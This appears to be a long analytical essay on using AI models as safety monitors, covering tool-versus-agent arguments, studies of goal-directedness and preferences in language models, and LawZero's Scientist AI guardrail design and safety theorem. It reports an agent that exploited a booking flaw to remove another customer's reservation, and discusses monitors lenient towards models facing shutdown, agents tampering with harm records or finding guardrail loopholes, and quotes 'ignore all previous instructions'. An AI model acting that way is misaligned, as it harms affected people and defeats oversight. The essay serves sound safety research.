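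Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool reports it to the user, along with its likely effects, the main alternatives and whether more data would help. The tool may misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer first, but nothing in its instructions rewards deception. Karnofsky contrasted the tool with an "oracle", which people often imagined as an agent with aims of its own, locked in a box and made to answer questions.

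The institute replied that much of the difficulty lies in choosing what to report. A chess program may recommend a move after examining billions of positions, far more than anyone can read. A program that explains the recommendation must select what to tell the user, and it needs a standard for doing so. If the standard is how well things turn out, a false report that leads the user to do the right thing scores higher than a true one that does not. Requiring accurate reports does not remove the problem, because the program could still choose among accurate reports according to how the user will react.

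This objection is weaker against a monitor than against a planner. A label or a probability needs little explanation, and developers can score it by whether the command broke a rule, regardless of what the reader did next. But Karnofsky's argument also depends on programmers being able to separate the calculation from what the program does with the result. Programmers don't write those steps separately in a neural network. Training adjusts all its weights together, so a network that returns only labels might still have learned to choose them for their effects.

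*Tools want to become agents* gives another argument against tools. If a user asks a tool for the best plan to achieve something, the best plan may be to let the tool itself act, since it may be the user's most capable resource. This is a problem for planners, but a monitor that judges one command at a time never has to produce such a plan.

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons, the first of which is economic. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. As programs improve, the person may also introduce more mistakes than they correct. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, humans at first chose most of the moves but now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

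Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to study, how long to calculate and which sources to consult. Gwern offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always refrain from acting, which makes it a tool, so it can match the tool where actions are useless and beat it where they help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

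That proof concerns the best performance an agent could reach. It does not show that a trained agent will hold back when it should, or that a director could tell whether it will. It also does not show how much acting adds to a model's ability. Some people reply that most of a language model's ability comes from predicting a fixed body of text, and that developers can add a thin layer of action.

Gwern's argument still applies to monitors. A monitor that can look up when anyone last used the customer table will judge a command to delete that table better than one that only reads the command. Directors therefore have good reason to give monitors more tools, and each tool makes the monitor a little more like an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online material, similarly argues that developers cannot make a model a docile tool just by wishing it, because training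 for effectiveness tends to make models more driven.

### Playing a character without sharing its aims

Language models are hard to classify as either tools or agents because they can write as an agent would. The writer known as Janus, and the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues, have described them as simulators or role-players. A model that has learned to continue many kinds of text can write a poisoner's diary without aiming to poison anyone, just as a novelist can.

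Shanahan's group describes a game of twenty questions in which the model says it has thought of an object. If the user asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, the model may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies. It had not settled on one. A character's apparent aim could be just as unsettled, and disappear when the conversation changes direction.

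But an aim that belongs only to a character can still do damage. If software carries out the character's command to delete files, the files are gone even if the model itself has no such aim. Training by reward also makes some characters more likely than others, and could turn a temporary role into a lasting tendency. The material a monitor reads, such as a history of past cooperation, may also change its role. The simulator view therefore gives directors another reason to withhold such material, but it does not guarantee that the monitor's verdicts will be neutral.

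### Three components of agency

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They divide it into three components:

- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- Affordances are the actions available to a system. A person who is fully conscious but completely paralysed has none.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that brings it about.

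Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, is meant to be highly intelligent. They limit its affordances by letting it return only probabilities, and they try to eliminate goal-directedness through training that ignores the consequences of its predictions. They restrict both so that some protection remains if one restriction fails.

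Their definition of a preference is strict. A classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has none, they say, but a classifier whose training counts one class double does. The mathematics shows why. Suppose that a command has probability *p* of being a violation and the monitor's estimate is *q*. If training multiplies the penalty on violations by *w*, the average penalty is

−*wp* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

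This is lowest when *q* = *wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*). With *w* = 1, the best estimate is the true probability. With *w* = 2, the best estimate for a command with a 10% chance of being a violation is about 18%. A director who worries more about misses than false alarms can avoid this distortion by lowering the threshold instead of changing the estimate. The classifier with *w* = 2 is biased, but it does not search for new ways to bring anything about, so it lacks a goal in the more demanding sense.

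Affordances are harder to limit than they may seem, because they depend on what other people and programs do with the output. A set of scales can only display a weight, as Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues note in *The Scientist AI*, an overview from Bengio's organisation LawZero. But if a factory connects the scales to a conveyor belt, the weight determines which parcels move. Similarly, a probability has little effect if it only appears on a screen, but it can halt a company's work if it is connected to a switch.

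### Five systems compared

The table applies these distinctions to five systems.

| System | Outcome it steers towards | Who chose the outcome | Means to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A set temperature at its sensor | The householder | Turning the heating on or off |
| Spam filter | None | Nobody | Giving each message a score |
| Chess engine | Winning the game | Its designers | Legal moves |
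| Language model asked for one label | None that its task requires | Nobody | Producing one word |
| The same model in a loop that can block commands | No forbidden command runs | The director | Blocking commands |

A thermostat steers, because it keeps the heating on for longer if someone opens a window. But it responds to a single number and has only one way to change it, so if someone puts a hot lamp beside the sensor, the room goes cold. A spam filter does not steer at all, because it gives a message the same score whether or not the recipient will ever read it.

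The chess engine has a much stronger goal. It searches for a way to win whatever the opponent plays. Yet it does nothing to stop someone from unplugging the computer, because it searches only moves on the board. A system can therefore be intelligent and goal-directed without being dangerous, as long as its goal and actions stay within a narrow domain.

A language model that must answer with a single label is a more puzzling case. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that such a choice has exactly the form of a standard economic model. The network gives each possible label *i* a score *v*ᵢ, and the probability of choosing it is

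P(*i*) = exp(*v*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ)

Economists read scores like these as utilities, so one can say the model prefers the labels it picks most often. If it answers "violation" 90% of the time, that label's score is ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than the other's. But a strong belief that the command breaks a rule could produce the same gap, and the formula can't distinguish that belief from a preference. The test for leniency can, because it changes only the stated consequence of the verdict.

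Now suppose the firm uses this model as its monitor, and a program blocks every command the model labels a violation. If the agent disguises a forbidden deletion in three different ways, the system may block all three. The model and program together therefore steer towards an outcome even when circumstances change. They form an agent in a modest sense, with an assigned goal and one kind of action.

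The model's own part has hardly changed, since it still answers one question at a time and keeps no memory between questions. Replacing parts of the system shows where a goal lies. If the firm swaps the model for another one, or even for a list of forbidden words, and the system still pursues the same outcome with more or less skill, that goal lies in the program and the policy. If the firm keeps the model but changes the program and the policy, and the verdicts still favour some unassigned outcome, such as keeping a particular agent running, that goal lies in the model. Connecting the model to a switch does not create such a goal, but it lets an existing one have real effects.

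The model becomes more of an agent as the program leaves more decisions to it. Suppose the firm gives the model a lasting memory and a choice of tools, and tells it to "keep the servers safe". The model must now decide what safety requires, and it can see the results of its earlier verdicts. Bengio and colleagues warn that even a pure predictor can become part of an agent if a program repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carries out the answers and feeds back the results. A director who wants a tool-like monitor should therefore ask the model only whether a command breaks a rule, and write the rest of the system in ordinary code.

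### Measuring goals in current models

Researchers have no established method for finding out what goals a model has. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, to reach a square in a grid with walls. They compared its moves with the best possible ones and used probes to reconstruct the map of the grid encoded in its internal activity.

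Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An association from training can thus lead a model away from its assigned goal without being a competing plan.

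The probes suggested that some failures came from wrong beliefs. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map. Some of that agreement must be chance, because in an open grid two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. Simple changes to the model's internal activity also did not reliably change its moves, so the evidence that the map guides those moves is incomplete.

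Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse heading for cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or simply food, and its path may fit all three. If the maze has no cheese, every path is equally good, so random wandering looks like perfect pursuit. These are serious problems for a general measure, but a director has the easier task of testing whether the monitor pursues particular outcomes it wasn't assigned. That doesn't require settling what the monitor "really" wants.

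Other researchers look for stable preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This tendency was stronger in more capable models.

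The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. This lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points, which means the models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time.

Both tendencies could matter for monitoring, because a monitor reads long, dull logs and gives unwelcome verdicts. But a monitor like the one in Claude Code does not choose its cases, and avoiding a question is different from answering it dishonestly. The risk is greater for an AI investigator that decides which files to read and when to stop.

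A model may also prefer an outcome without working for it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The rankings they estimated from these choices predicted 94% of further choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition.

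Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since work done after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. Their rankings therefore did not act as motives here. But when the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. What a model reads about the consequences of its work can evidently make that work worse, so a monitor's verdicts might also suffer.

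A model's preferences also change with the setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. They asked the same questions both in isolation and as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The models' preferences stayed in broadly the same order, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. In comparisons of countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed significant shifts in 33 of 60 tests, compared with 15 of 60 for the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

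This can be true even though Wang and colleagues found that more capable models have more consistent preferences. They measured consistency by how rarely a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. A model can avoid such cycles within each setting and still have different preferences in different settings. Even within one setting, a model's numerical judgements can be less consistent than its rankings. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical estimates of people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function fitted the answers. Because the models were judging people's preferences, the results are only indirect evidence about the models' own.

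Together, these results make it unlikely that current models pursue one fixed set of goals everywhere. They do not show that a general-purpose model would be a goal-free monitor, because a narrow tendency, such as leniency towards a model facing shutdown, can affect its monitoring without being part of any larger aim. A model that gives reassuring results when tested in a chat window may also behave differently as a monitor.

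The director therefore has to test the monitor in the setting where it will work, changing one irrelevant feature at a time, such as the length of the log or how unwelcome the verdict will be. Small effects take many cases to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 15%, the director needs roughly 700 known violations in each version of the test. The result covers only the features the director thought to change.

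## A predictor without goals as a safety check

Instead of testing a monitor for unassigned goals, developers could train it in a way that should not produce any. Bengio's organisation LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI with this aim. Ordinary software would use the model's probabilities to block harmful answers and actions.

### A ceiling on the probability of harm

Several theories about the world may fit the available data but disagree about how dangerous a proposed action is. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an upper limit on the true probability of harm that holds even though nobody knows which theory is true.

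Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the committee votes, the majority may overrule the one member who sees the danger. If it always follows its most pessimistic member, it is safe but may never approve anything, because that member's theory may be far-fetched. They therefore follow the most pessimistic theory among those that are still plausible. They measure plausibility by a theory's posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability (before anyone saw the data) multiplied by the probability the theory gave to the data.

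Their rule ranks the theories from most to least plausible. It keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least a fraction *c* of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds at all times:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

This holds only if the true theory is among the candidates and *c* is smaller than δ times that theory's prior probability. The table gives an invented example.

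| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm if the action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 60% |

Averaging the theories gives an 8.1% probability of harm. With *c* at 0.01, the rule keeps all three theories and the ceiling is 60%. With *c* at 0.2, it drops theory C, whose 10% weight is less than a fifth of the total, and the ceiling falls to 5%. But 95% confidence requires *c* to be less than a twentieth of the true theory's prior. A cut-off of 0.2 can never meet that requirement, and 0.01 meets it only if the prior was above 20%.

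A simulated game with ten levers showed the drawback of caution. Pulling a lever earned a reward, but the game exploded if the reward exceeded a limit, so seeking higher rewards conflicted with safety. Over 10,000 rounds, a cut-off near zero prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every move, while a cut-off near one led to frequent explosions. Cut-offs in between did roughly as well as averaging the theories. The game had 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start, so 95% confidence would have required a cut-off below 0.00005, which is low enough to make the rule of little use.

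The rule is useful for monitoring because it can reject an agent's first attempt to tamper with the record of harm. As long as the record is accurate, data cannot distinguish the theory "harm occurred" from the theory "the system recorded harm", and an agent could exploit this by tampering. With a low enough cut-off, the rule probably keeps both theories, so it can reject the first attempt if the true theory counts the attempt as harm.

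Bengio and colleagues left several problems open, including how to compute such probabilities for realistic theories and how to describe harm in ordinary language.

### Separating claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how Scientist AI would answer such questions in ordinary language. The main part of Scientist AI, the predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. For "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05.

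Because an ordinary language model imitates human text, it can pick up the aims and deceptions in it. Bengio and colleagues would use much the same text but label it differently. They would label direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and everything else as a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. If a comment in the firm's database reads "old data, safe to delete", the training data would record that a certain employee wrote those words in March, leaving open whether the data are safe to delete.

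For most topics, such as what people want or why a government fell, the data contain only claims. When a record says that somebody claimed X, training must therefore include "X is true" as a possible part of the explanation and estimate its probability. Thousands of people may write that the Earth is flat, but a shared false belief explains those records better than a flat Earth does, because it also fits the rest of the data. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that the model needs the verified facts mainly to learn how to express a fact as opposed to a claim. A user can then ask about politics or psychology in the factual form.

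A second component, the explainer, suggests intermediate statements that bear on a question. Suppose the question is whether a command will destroy data that the firm cannot restore. The explainer might suggest "a recent backup exists". If the predictor gives that statement a probability of 70%, and puts the probability of permanent loss at 1% with a backup and 60% without one, the answer is

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.187

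or about 19%. An engineer who reads this explanation can check whether the backup exists.

Each of these answers is meant to be the posterior probability given the data, with a prior that favours simpler explanations. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it estimates this probability without being influenced by the effects of its answers, so an honest predictor can still be wrong.

### Training that ignores the effects of answers

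Developers often reward current models for the effects of their answers, for example when a user likes what a model wrote. Scientist AI's training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that it must never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers cause after release. The predictor's score depends only on a fixed collection of past records and the prior.

This rules out some ordinary practices, such as releasing ten versions of the predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts come true most often. That would select for effects on the world, since a forecast can come true because people act on it. Developers may record what happened after release, but only as data for training a later predictor.

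Earlier proposals for question-answering AI often assumed that developers would reward correct predictions about the future. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that such a system would have a reason to lie now if the lie brought it more computing power, and a reason to make the world simpler and so easier to predict. A predictor that only has to fit past data gains nothing by doing either. It can still forecast the effects of its own answers, as a climate model can forecast the effects of a policy without favouring it.

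Bengio and colleagues also formally define consequence-invariant training. Swapping the labels of futures with equal prior probability turns a predictor into a relabelled counterpart, and training is consequence-invariant if it treats the two predictors alike. An objective that favours predictors for bringing about future A instead of future B fails, because swapping A and B would change the scores. The ideal posterior passes, since it gives the two futures the same probability unless the data distinguish them.

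A small example shows how far this protects against steering. A number moves one step left or right at a time, and predicting a step to the right makes that step more likely. A predictor with mirror symmetry can push the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image, but it cannot push it towards 5 from both sides, because symmetry would require it to push towards −5 as well. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse.

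### The guardrail rule

Somebody still has to prevent the predictor from giving a truthful answer to a dangerous question. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software obtains two more estimates from the predictor. One is the probability *p*₁ of a specified harm *H* if the software releases the answer, and the other is the probability *p*₀ of the same harm if it releases nothing. The rule compares their log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

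excess = ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)), or zero if this is negative

If the excess is at or above a threshold, the software withholds the answer. It can check an agent in the same way, by comparing running a command with blocking it.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, and the chance that releasing this figure leads to harm at 30%. If the chance of harm without an answer is 5%, the excess is about 2.1. The table compares this case with two others, using a threshold of 0.5.

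| Harm without release | Harm with release | Added probability | Excess log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 25 percentage points | 2.10 | Withheld |
| 40% | 50% | 10 percentage points | 0.41 | Released |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.69 | Withheld |

The rule releases an answer that adds ten percentage points to the risk and withholds one that adds a hundred-thousandth as much, because the change in log-odds measures how many times larger the odds become. A threshold of 0.5 lets the odds grow by up to about 65%, whatever they were before. A director who wants to minimise the expected number of harms should limit the added probability instead. But a limit of, say, five percentage points would let through every answer that makes a very rare catastrophe a thousand times more likely. One remedy would be to withhold an answer that exceeds either limit.

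The result in the one-in-a-million case also depends on how the exact definition handles extreme probabilities. To avoid infinite log-odds, the rule raises any probability below a small number ε to ε and lowers any above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. The software withholds the answer in the bottom row only if ε is below about 1.2 in a million. If ε is one in 10,000, both probabilities become one in 10,000, so the excess is zero and the software releases the answer.

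How broadly the designer describes the harm matters just as much. Suppose a command has a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the firm's customer table. If *H* is "this command destroys the table", blocking the command reduces the probability to almost nothing. With ε at one in a million, the excess is about 4.6 and the software blocks the command. If *H* is "the firm loses data this year", which has a 5% chance anyway, the excess is only 0.002 and the software lets the same command run. Bengio regards the choice of threshold as a decision for society, but that choice means little until somebody has also settled the wording of the harm.

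Small increases can also add up. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.49 would all pass, but together they would raise a 1% risk to about 58%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, *A*_safe, on the excess for the whole deployment. They suggest dividing this limit among the answers, but leave the details to future work. Dividing a total of 0.5 equally among 1,000 answers would mean withholding any answer that raised a 1% risk to 1.0005%.

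The rule works only if doing nothing is safe. Withholding an answer usually is, but blocking an action is not always. If an agent is halfway through moving a database, blocking its next command could corrupt the data, so the software needs a safe fallback.

The guardrail is also less pessimistic than the 2024 rule. The predictor's estimate averages over theories, so in the example with theories A, B and C it would be 8.1% instead of 60%. The estimate is therefore no longer an upper bound on the true probability of harm. To compensate, Bengio and colleagues recommend a conservative threshold and more refusals when the predictor is uncertain.

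### What the safety theorem says

Training could still produce a harmful predictor by accident, on the way to the ideal one. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail raises the log-odds of *H* by more than *A*_safe compared with never answering at all. Their theorem says that, at every step of training,

probability of obtaining a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

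A very large number of networks with random weights can be sorted into bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. *C*_bad is a limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

The bound holds within each band because training multiplies the dangerous share by at most *C*_bad, and the original share is at most *R*_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is a weighted average of the bands' shares after training, so it is also at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

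If *R*_shell is one in a billion and *C*_bad is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. With the same *R*_shell and a *C*_bad of a billion, the bound is 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. If *R*_shell is 1%, even a *C*_bad of 50 gives a bound of 50%. The theorem is informative only when *C*_bad is well below 1/*R*_shell, and nobody can yet calculate either number.

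The argument that *R*_shell is tiny starts from the idea that serious harm takes many coordinated steps. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates this with Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a player needs a hundred good moves, random play succeeds once in 10²⁰⁰ games. In a similar example from the 2026 paper, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. If 1% of predictors would wrongly approve any given message, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would approve them all.

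Bengio and colleagues point out that the theorem does not assume that errors are independent, but the tiny number depends on that assumption. One flaw could cause all 10,000 errors, as when two monitors miss the same violations. For example, a predictor that generally underestimates psychological harm might approve every message. If one predictor in a thousand had this flaw, *R*_shell would be at least 0.001, and a *C*_bad of 100 would raise the bound to 10%. The appendix acknowledges that dangerous predictors may be much less rare if harmful errors coincide with directions in which networks vary a great deal with little change in loss.

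The argument that *C*_bad is small relies on consequence-invariant training. Such training does not reward predictors for causing harm, so it could favour dangerous ones only through an accidental connection with something it does reward, such as accuracy. This makes a large *C*_bad less likely but does not quantify it.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The inequality holds for a given *C*_bad | Proved |
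| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| *C*_bad is small | Argued |
| *R*_shell is small for the harms that matter | Argued |
| Factual statements keep their ordinary meaning in training | Argued |
| With enough training, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior | Assumed |
| Even an ideal predictor with the guardrail stays within *A*_safe | Assumed |

A reader who doubts that *C*_bad is small can still rely on a weaker result. If the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, and the ideal posterior is safe with the guardrail, then the trained system eventually becomes safe too. But this result does not establish how much training is enough.

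Developers could also look for evidence against the theorem's premises by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would show that *R*_shell or *C*_bad is too large. Finding none would be weaker evidence that the premises hold, because the search might miss rare cases, and random networks almost never predict well enough to show what is typical at low loss.

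### Hidden goals and unexpressed knowledge

A network could acquire a goal by accident and still predict accurately during training. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network must eventually underestimate harm on many questions to get past the guardrail. These errors raise its loss if training includes enough questions about safety, and few networks with any given loss make the particular errors needed to get past the guardrail.

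This reply works best for harms that require many false answers. Loss is an average, so a network that answers a million questions well and ten crucial ones falsely may score almost the same as an honest one. The argument covers harms that require either many deviations from the ideal answers or very large ones. For a monitor, a single wrong verdict may be enough to cause harm, such as approving a command that sends out an access key. The risk also depends on whether networks that predict very well tend to develop goals. If they do, dangerous predictors could be common among the most accurate ones, even though nothing in training rewards a goal.

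The predictor's answers may also leave out some of what its network has learned. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Scientist AI addresses part of the problem by building its explanations from statements in ordinary language, each with a probability that the developer can query. A false explanation has to fit the probabilities of many related statements, because training penalises inconsistencies. But the network might still contain information that no such statement captures.

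Bengio therefore claims only one-sided honesty. With enough data and computing, the predictor may fail to reveal something, but users can trust it when it is confident. At one level of strictness, the failure that Bengio and colleagues want to exclude is giving a probability below 5% when the ideal answer is above 10%, or above 95% when the ideal answer is below 90%. They show that such failures become rare if the predictor approaches the ideal posterior on the questions it will receive.

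Rare failures can still matter if an agent looks for them. The statements could also lose their ordinary meaning, so that "this command is harmless" comes to mean something slightly different. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named this drift. He argued that a distorted meaning would fit badly with paraphrases, translations and contradictions elsewhere in the data, but said he could not rule it out completely. Developers could test for drift by asking the same question in several forms.

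### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can influence the event it describes. If voters trust the predictor, a forecast that a candidate has an 80% chance of winning might attract enough support to make it true, while a forecast of 20% might also come true by discouraging supporters. Either forecast could be accurate, so accuracy alone gives no basis for choosing between them. LawZero describes a more blatant case in which a footballer predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose.

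In Scientist AI, the software asks for the probability of an event on the assumption that it releases a particular forecast. It then looks for a forecast *q* that remains correct after its own release:

*q* = P(event, if the software releases *q*)

In the election example, 20% and 80% both satisfy this equation. The software chooses between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as picking the one with the lower predicted risk of harm. Sometimes no forecast satisfies the equation. Suppose any forecast below 50% motivates supporters and gives the candidate an 80% chance, while any forecast of 50% or more makes them complacent and gives the candidate a 20% chance. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 30 percentage points, and the software can only release the least inaccurate one or release nothing.

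This moves the choice from the network to the software, where people can see it, but somebody still has to make it. The method is more straightforward for a monitor. If a monitor warns that a command will delete the customer table and the software blocks the command, the table survives. A developer who scored the monitor on what happened next would count the warning as a mistake and might train the monitor to stop giving such warnings. The developer can avoid this by asking what would happen *if the command ran*.

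### Harms missing from the data

The theorem measures danger by the ideal posterior, whose accuracy depends on the data behind it. If nothing in the data indicates that a certain combination of commands can destroy a backup, even a perfect predictor will approve that combination. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a separate question that their theorems do not settle.

The design should cope with some unfamiliar harms because it looks for causes as well as similar cases. A predictor that has learned how a storage system works might recognise a new way to damage it. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that a predictor without enough information would give a probability far from 0 and 1, which should lead the guardrail to refuse.

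That is reasonable for a question where a predictor with no evidence would answer about 50%, but it fails for rare events. If one command in 10,000 does harm and the predictor has no specific information about a command, it should estimate the risk at 0.01%. A low estimate can therefore mean that the predictor has good evidence of safety or that it has hardly any evidence. Bengio proposes training the system to report a confidence interval as well, which would help distinguish the two cases if the intervals are reliable.

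### Whether a predictor would be too weak

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical essay, argues that a system that cannot act will always lag behind those that can, mainly because data showing that things happen together do not show which causes which. A scientist finds out by intervening, and reinforcement learning lets an AI do the same. One commenter replied that causes generally come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly, so a model can learn a good deal from text. The author answered that such a model would only index existing knowledge.

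The argument doesn't account for data from other people's experiments. Medical trials and server logs record what happened after somebody intervened, and a predictor can learn from them without acting itself. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that software around the predictor could use it to choose new experiments by estimating how much each would reduce uncertainty, and could reject harmful ones. That would make the whole system an agent, and it would be slower than an AI that learns while it acts, so Gwern's argument that agents will outperform tools still partly holds.

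The essay also raises the familiar worry that a tool's best plan for curing cancer, for instance, might involve building an agent. This worry applies more to the agents that Bengio hopes to build from the predictor later. The predictor itself does not write plans, and the guardrail should withhold any probability whose release is likely to lead to harm.

Limited capability matters less in a monitor because it does not have to do the agent's work. Bengio expects a guardrail to need less computing power than a general model because it specialises in predicting harm. But he concedes that a smarter agent might find loopholes in it. He told 80,000 Hours that the case is "hopeless" if somebody trains an agent specifically to defeat an imperfect guardrail. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together and keeping the agent away from questions where the guardrail is unreliable. A director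 who uses the predictor to check another company's agent cannot do this.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Bengio and colleagues list several problems that their safety argument does not cover:

- People may deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm.
- The predictor may make honest, uncoordinated mistakes for lack of data or computing power.
- Somebody may design the questions, the training data or the prior to produce harmful answers.
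- Several predictors may interact in ways that make the whole system less safe than each one alone.
- Developers may build an unsafe agent around a safe predictor.

Most of the missed violations in published tests probably came from ordinary mistakes rather than hidden goals, so a monitor that met every condition of the theorem could still miss many violations. Scientist AI may resist prompt injection better than current models, because it would treat "ignore all previous instructions" only as words that somebody wrote. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection but have not tested it.

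Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, present Scientist AI as one safeguard among several. They describe an Australian user who asked an agent about moving up a gym's waiting list. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the list. It could not restore the booking. A predictor might have foreseen the harm to the other customer, but a simple permission check in the booking system would have prevented it without any AI.

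### A design without a working system

Nobody has yet shown a working Scientist AI. The 2026 paper contains no experiments and does not specify a complete method for labelling the data. The lever game tested a different rule on a problem small enough to calculate exactly. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under development.

Bengio described two kinds of planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about ten billion weights, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models trained on the same data. In the other, it would take an existing model and train it further with the new objective and labels. Both would test whether honesty improves without a loss of ability. In early work, most of the open models the team tried scored lower on standard tests after any further training. Bengio suspects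 that their developers had trained them too closely to those tests.

The mathematical guarantee requires training from scratch, which is very expensive for a large model. Bengio said LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and expected hundreds of millions from governments. He thought this would pay for a demonstration but not for a full-sized system, which would cost billions. Using Scientist AI to monitor an equally capable model would roughly double the computing cost.

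Critics doubt there is enough time to develop a predictor without goals. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, argued that if fixing the worst faults of current systems could reduce the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, that would be worth four times as much as a perfect method that removed the last 10%. Safety researchers might therefore do more good by improving today's monitors. Bengio replied that people can pursue both approaches, and that even a 1% risk of disaster is unacceptable. He plans to release rougher versions first, starting with a guardrail that companies could add to their existing monitors.

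The version most likely to be ready in time is therefore an existing model with extra training, which the theorem does not cover. Such a model would start with the tendencies from its earlier training, including any leniency towards other models. It could still be useful as a second monitor if the extra training made its errors less like the first monitor's, although both models would have learned from much of the same text.

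## How faithfully models apply the rules they are given

A monitor without goals would not skew its verdicts to help another model, but it could still misapply the director's policy, because it has to interpret the policy's wording for each command.

### What applying a rule requires

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the difficulty in 1958 with a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He argued that general words have a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones that the wording alone does not settle. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this open texture. Better drafting can shrink the penumbra but cannot remove it, because nobody can foresee every situation.

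Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. Suppose veterans want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but if the rule is meant to keep the park quiet and safe, there is little reason to exclude it.

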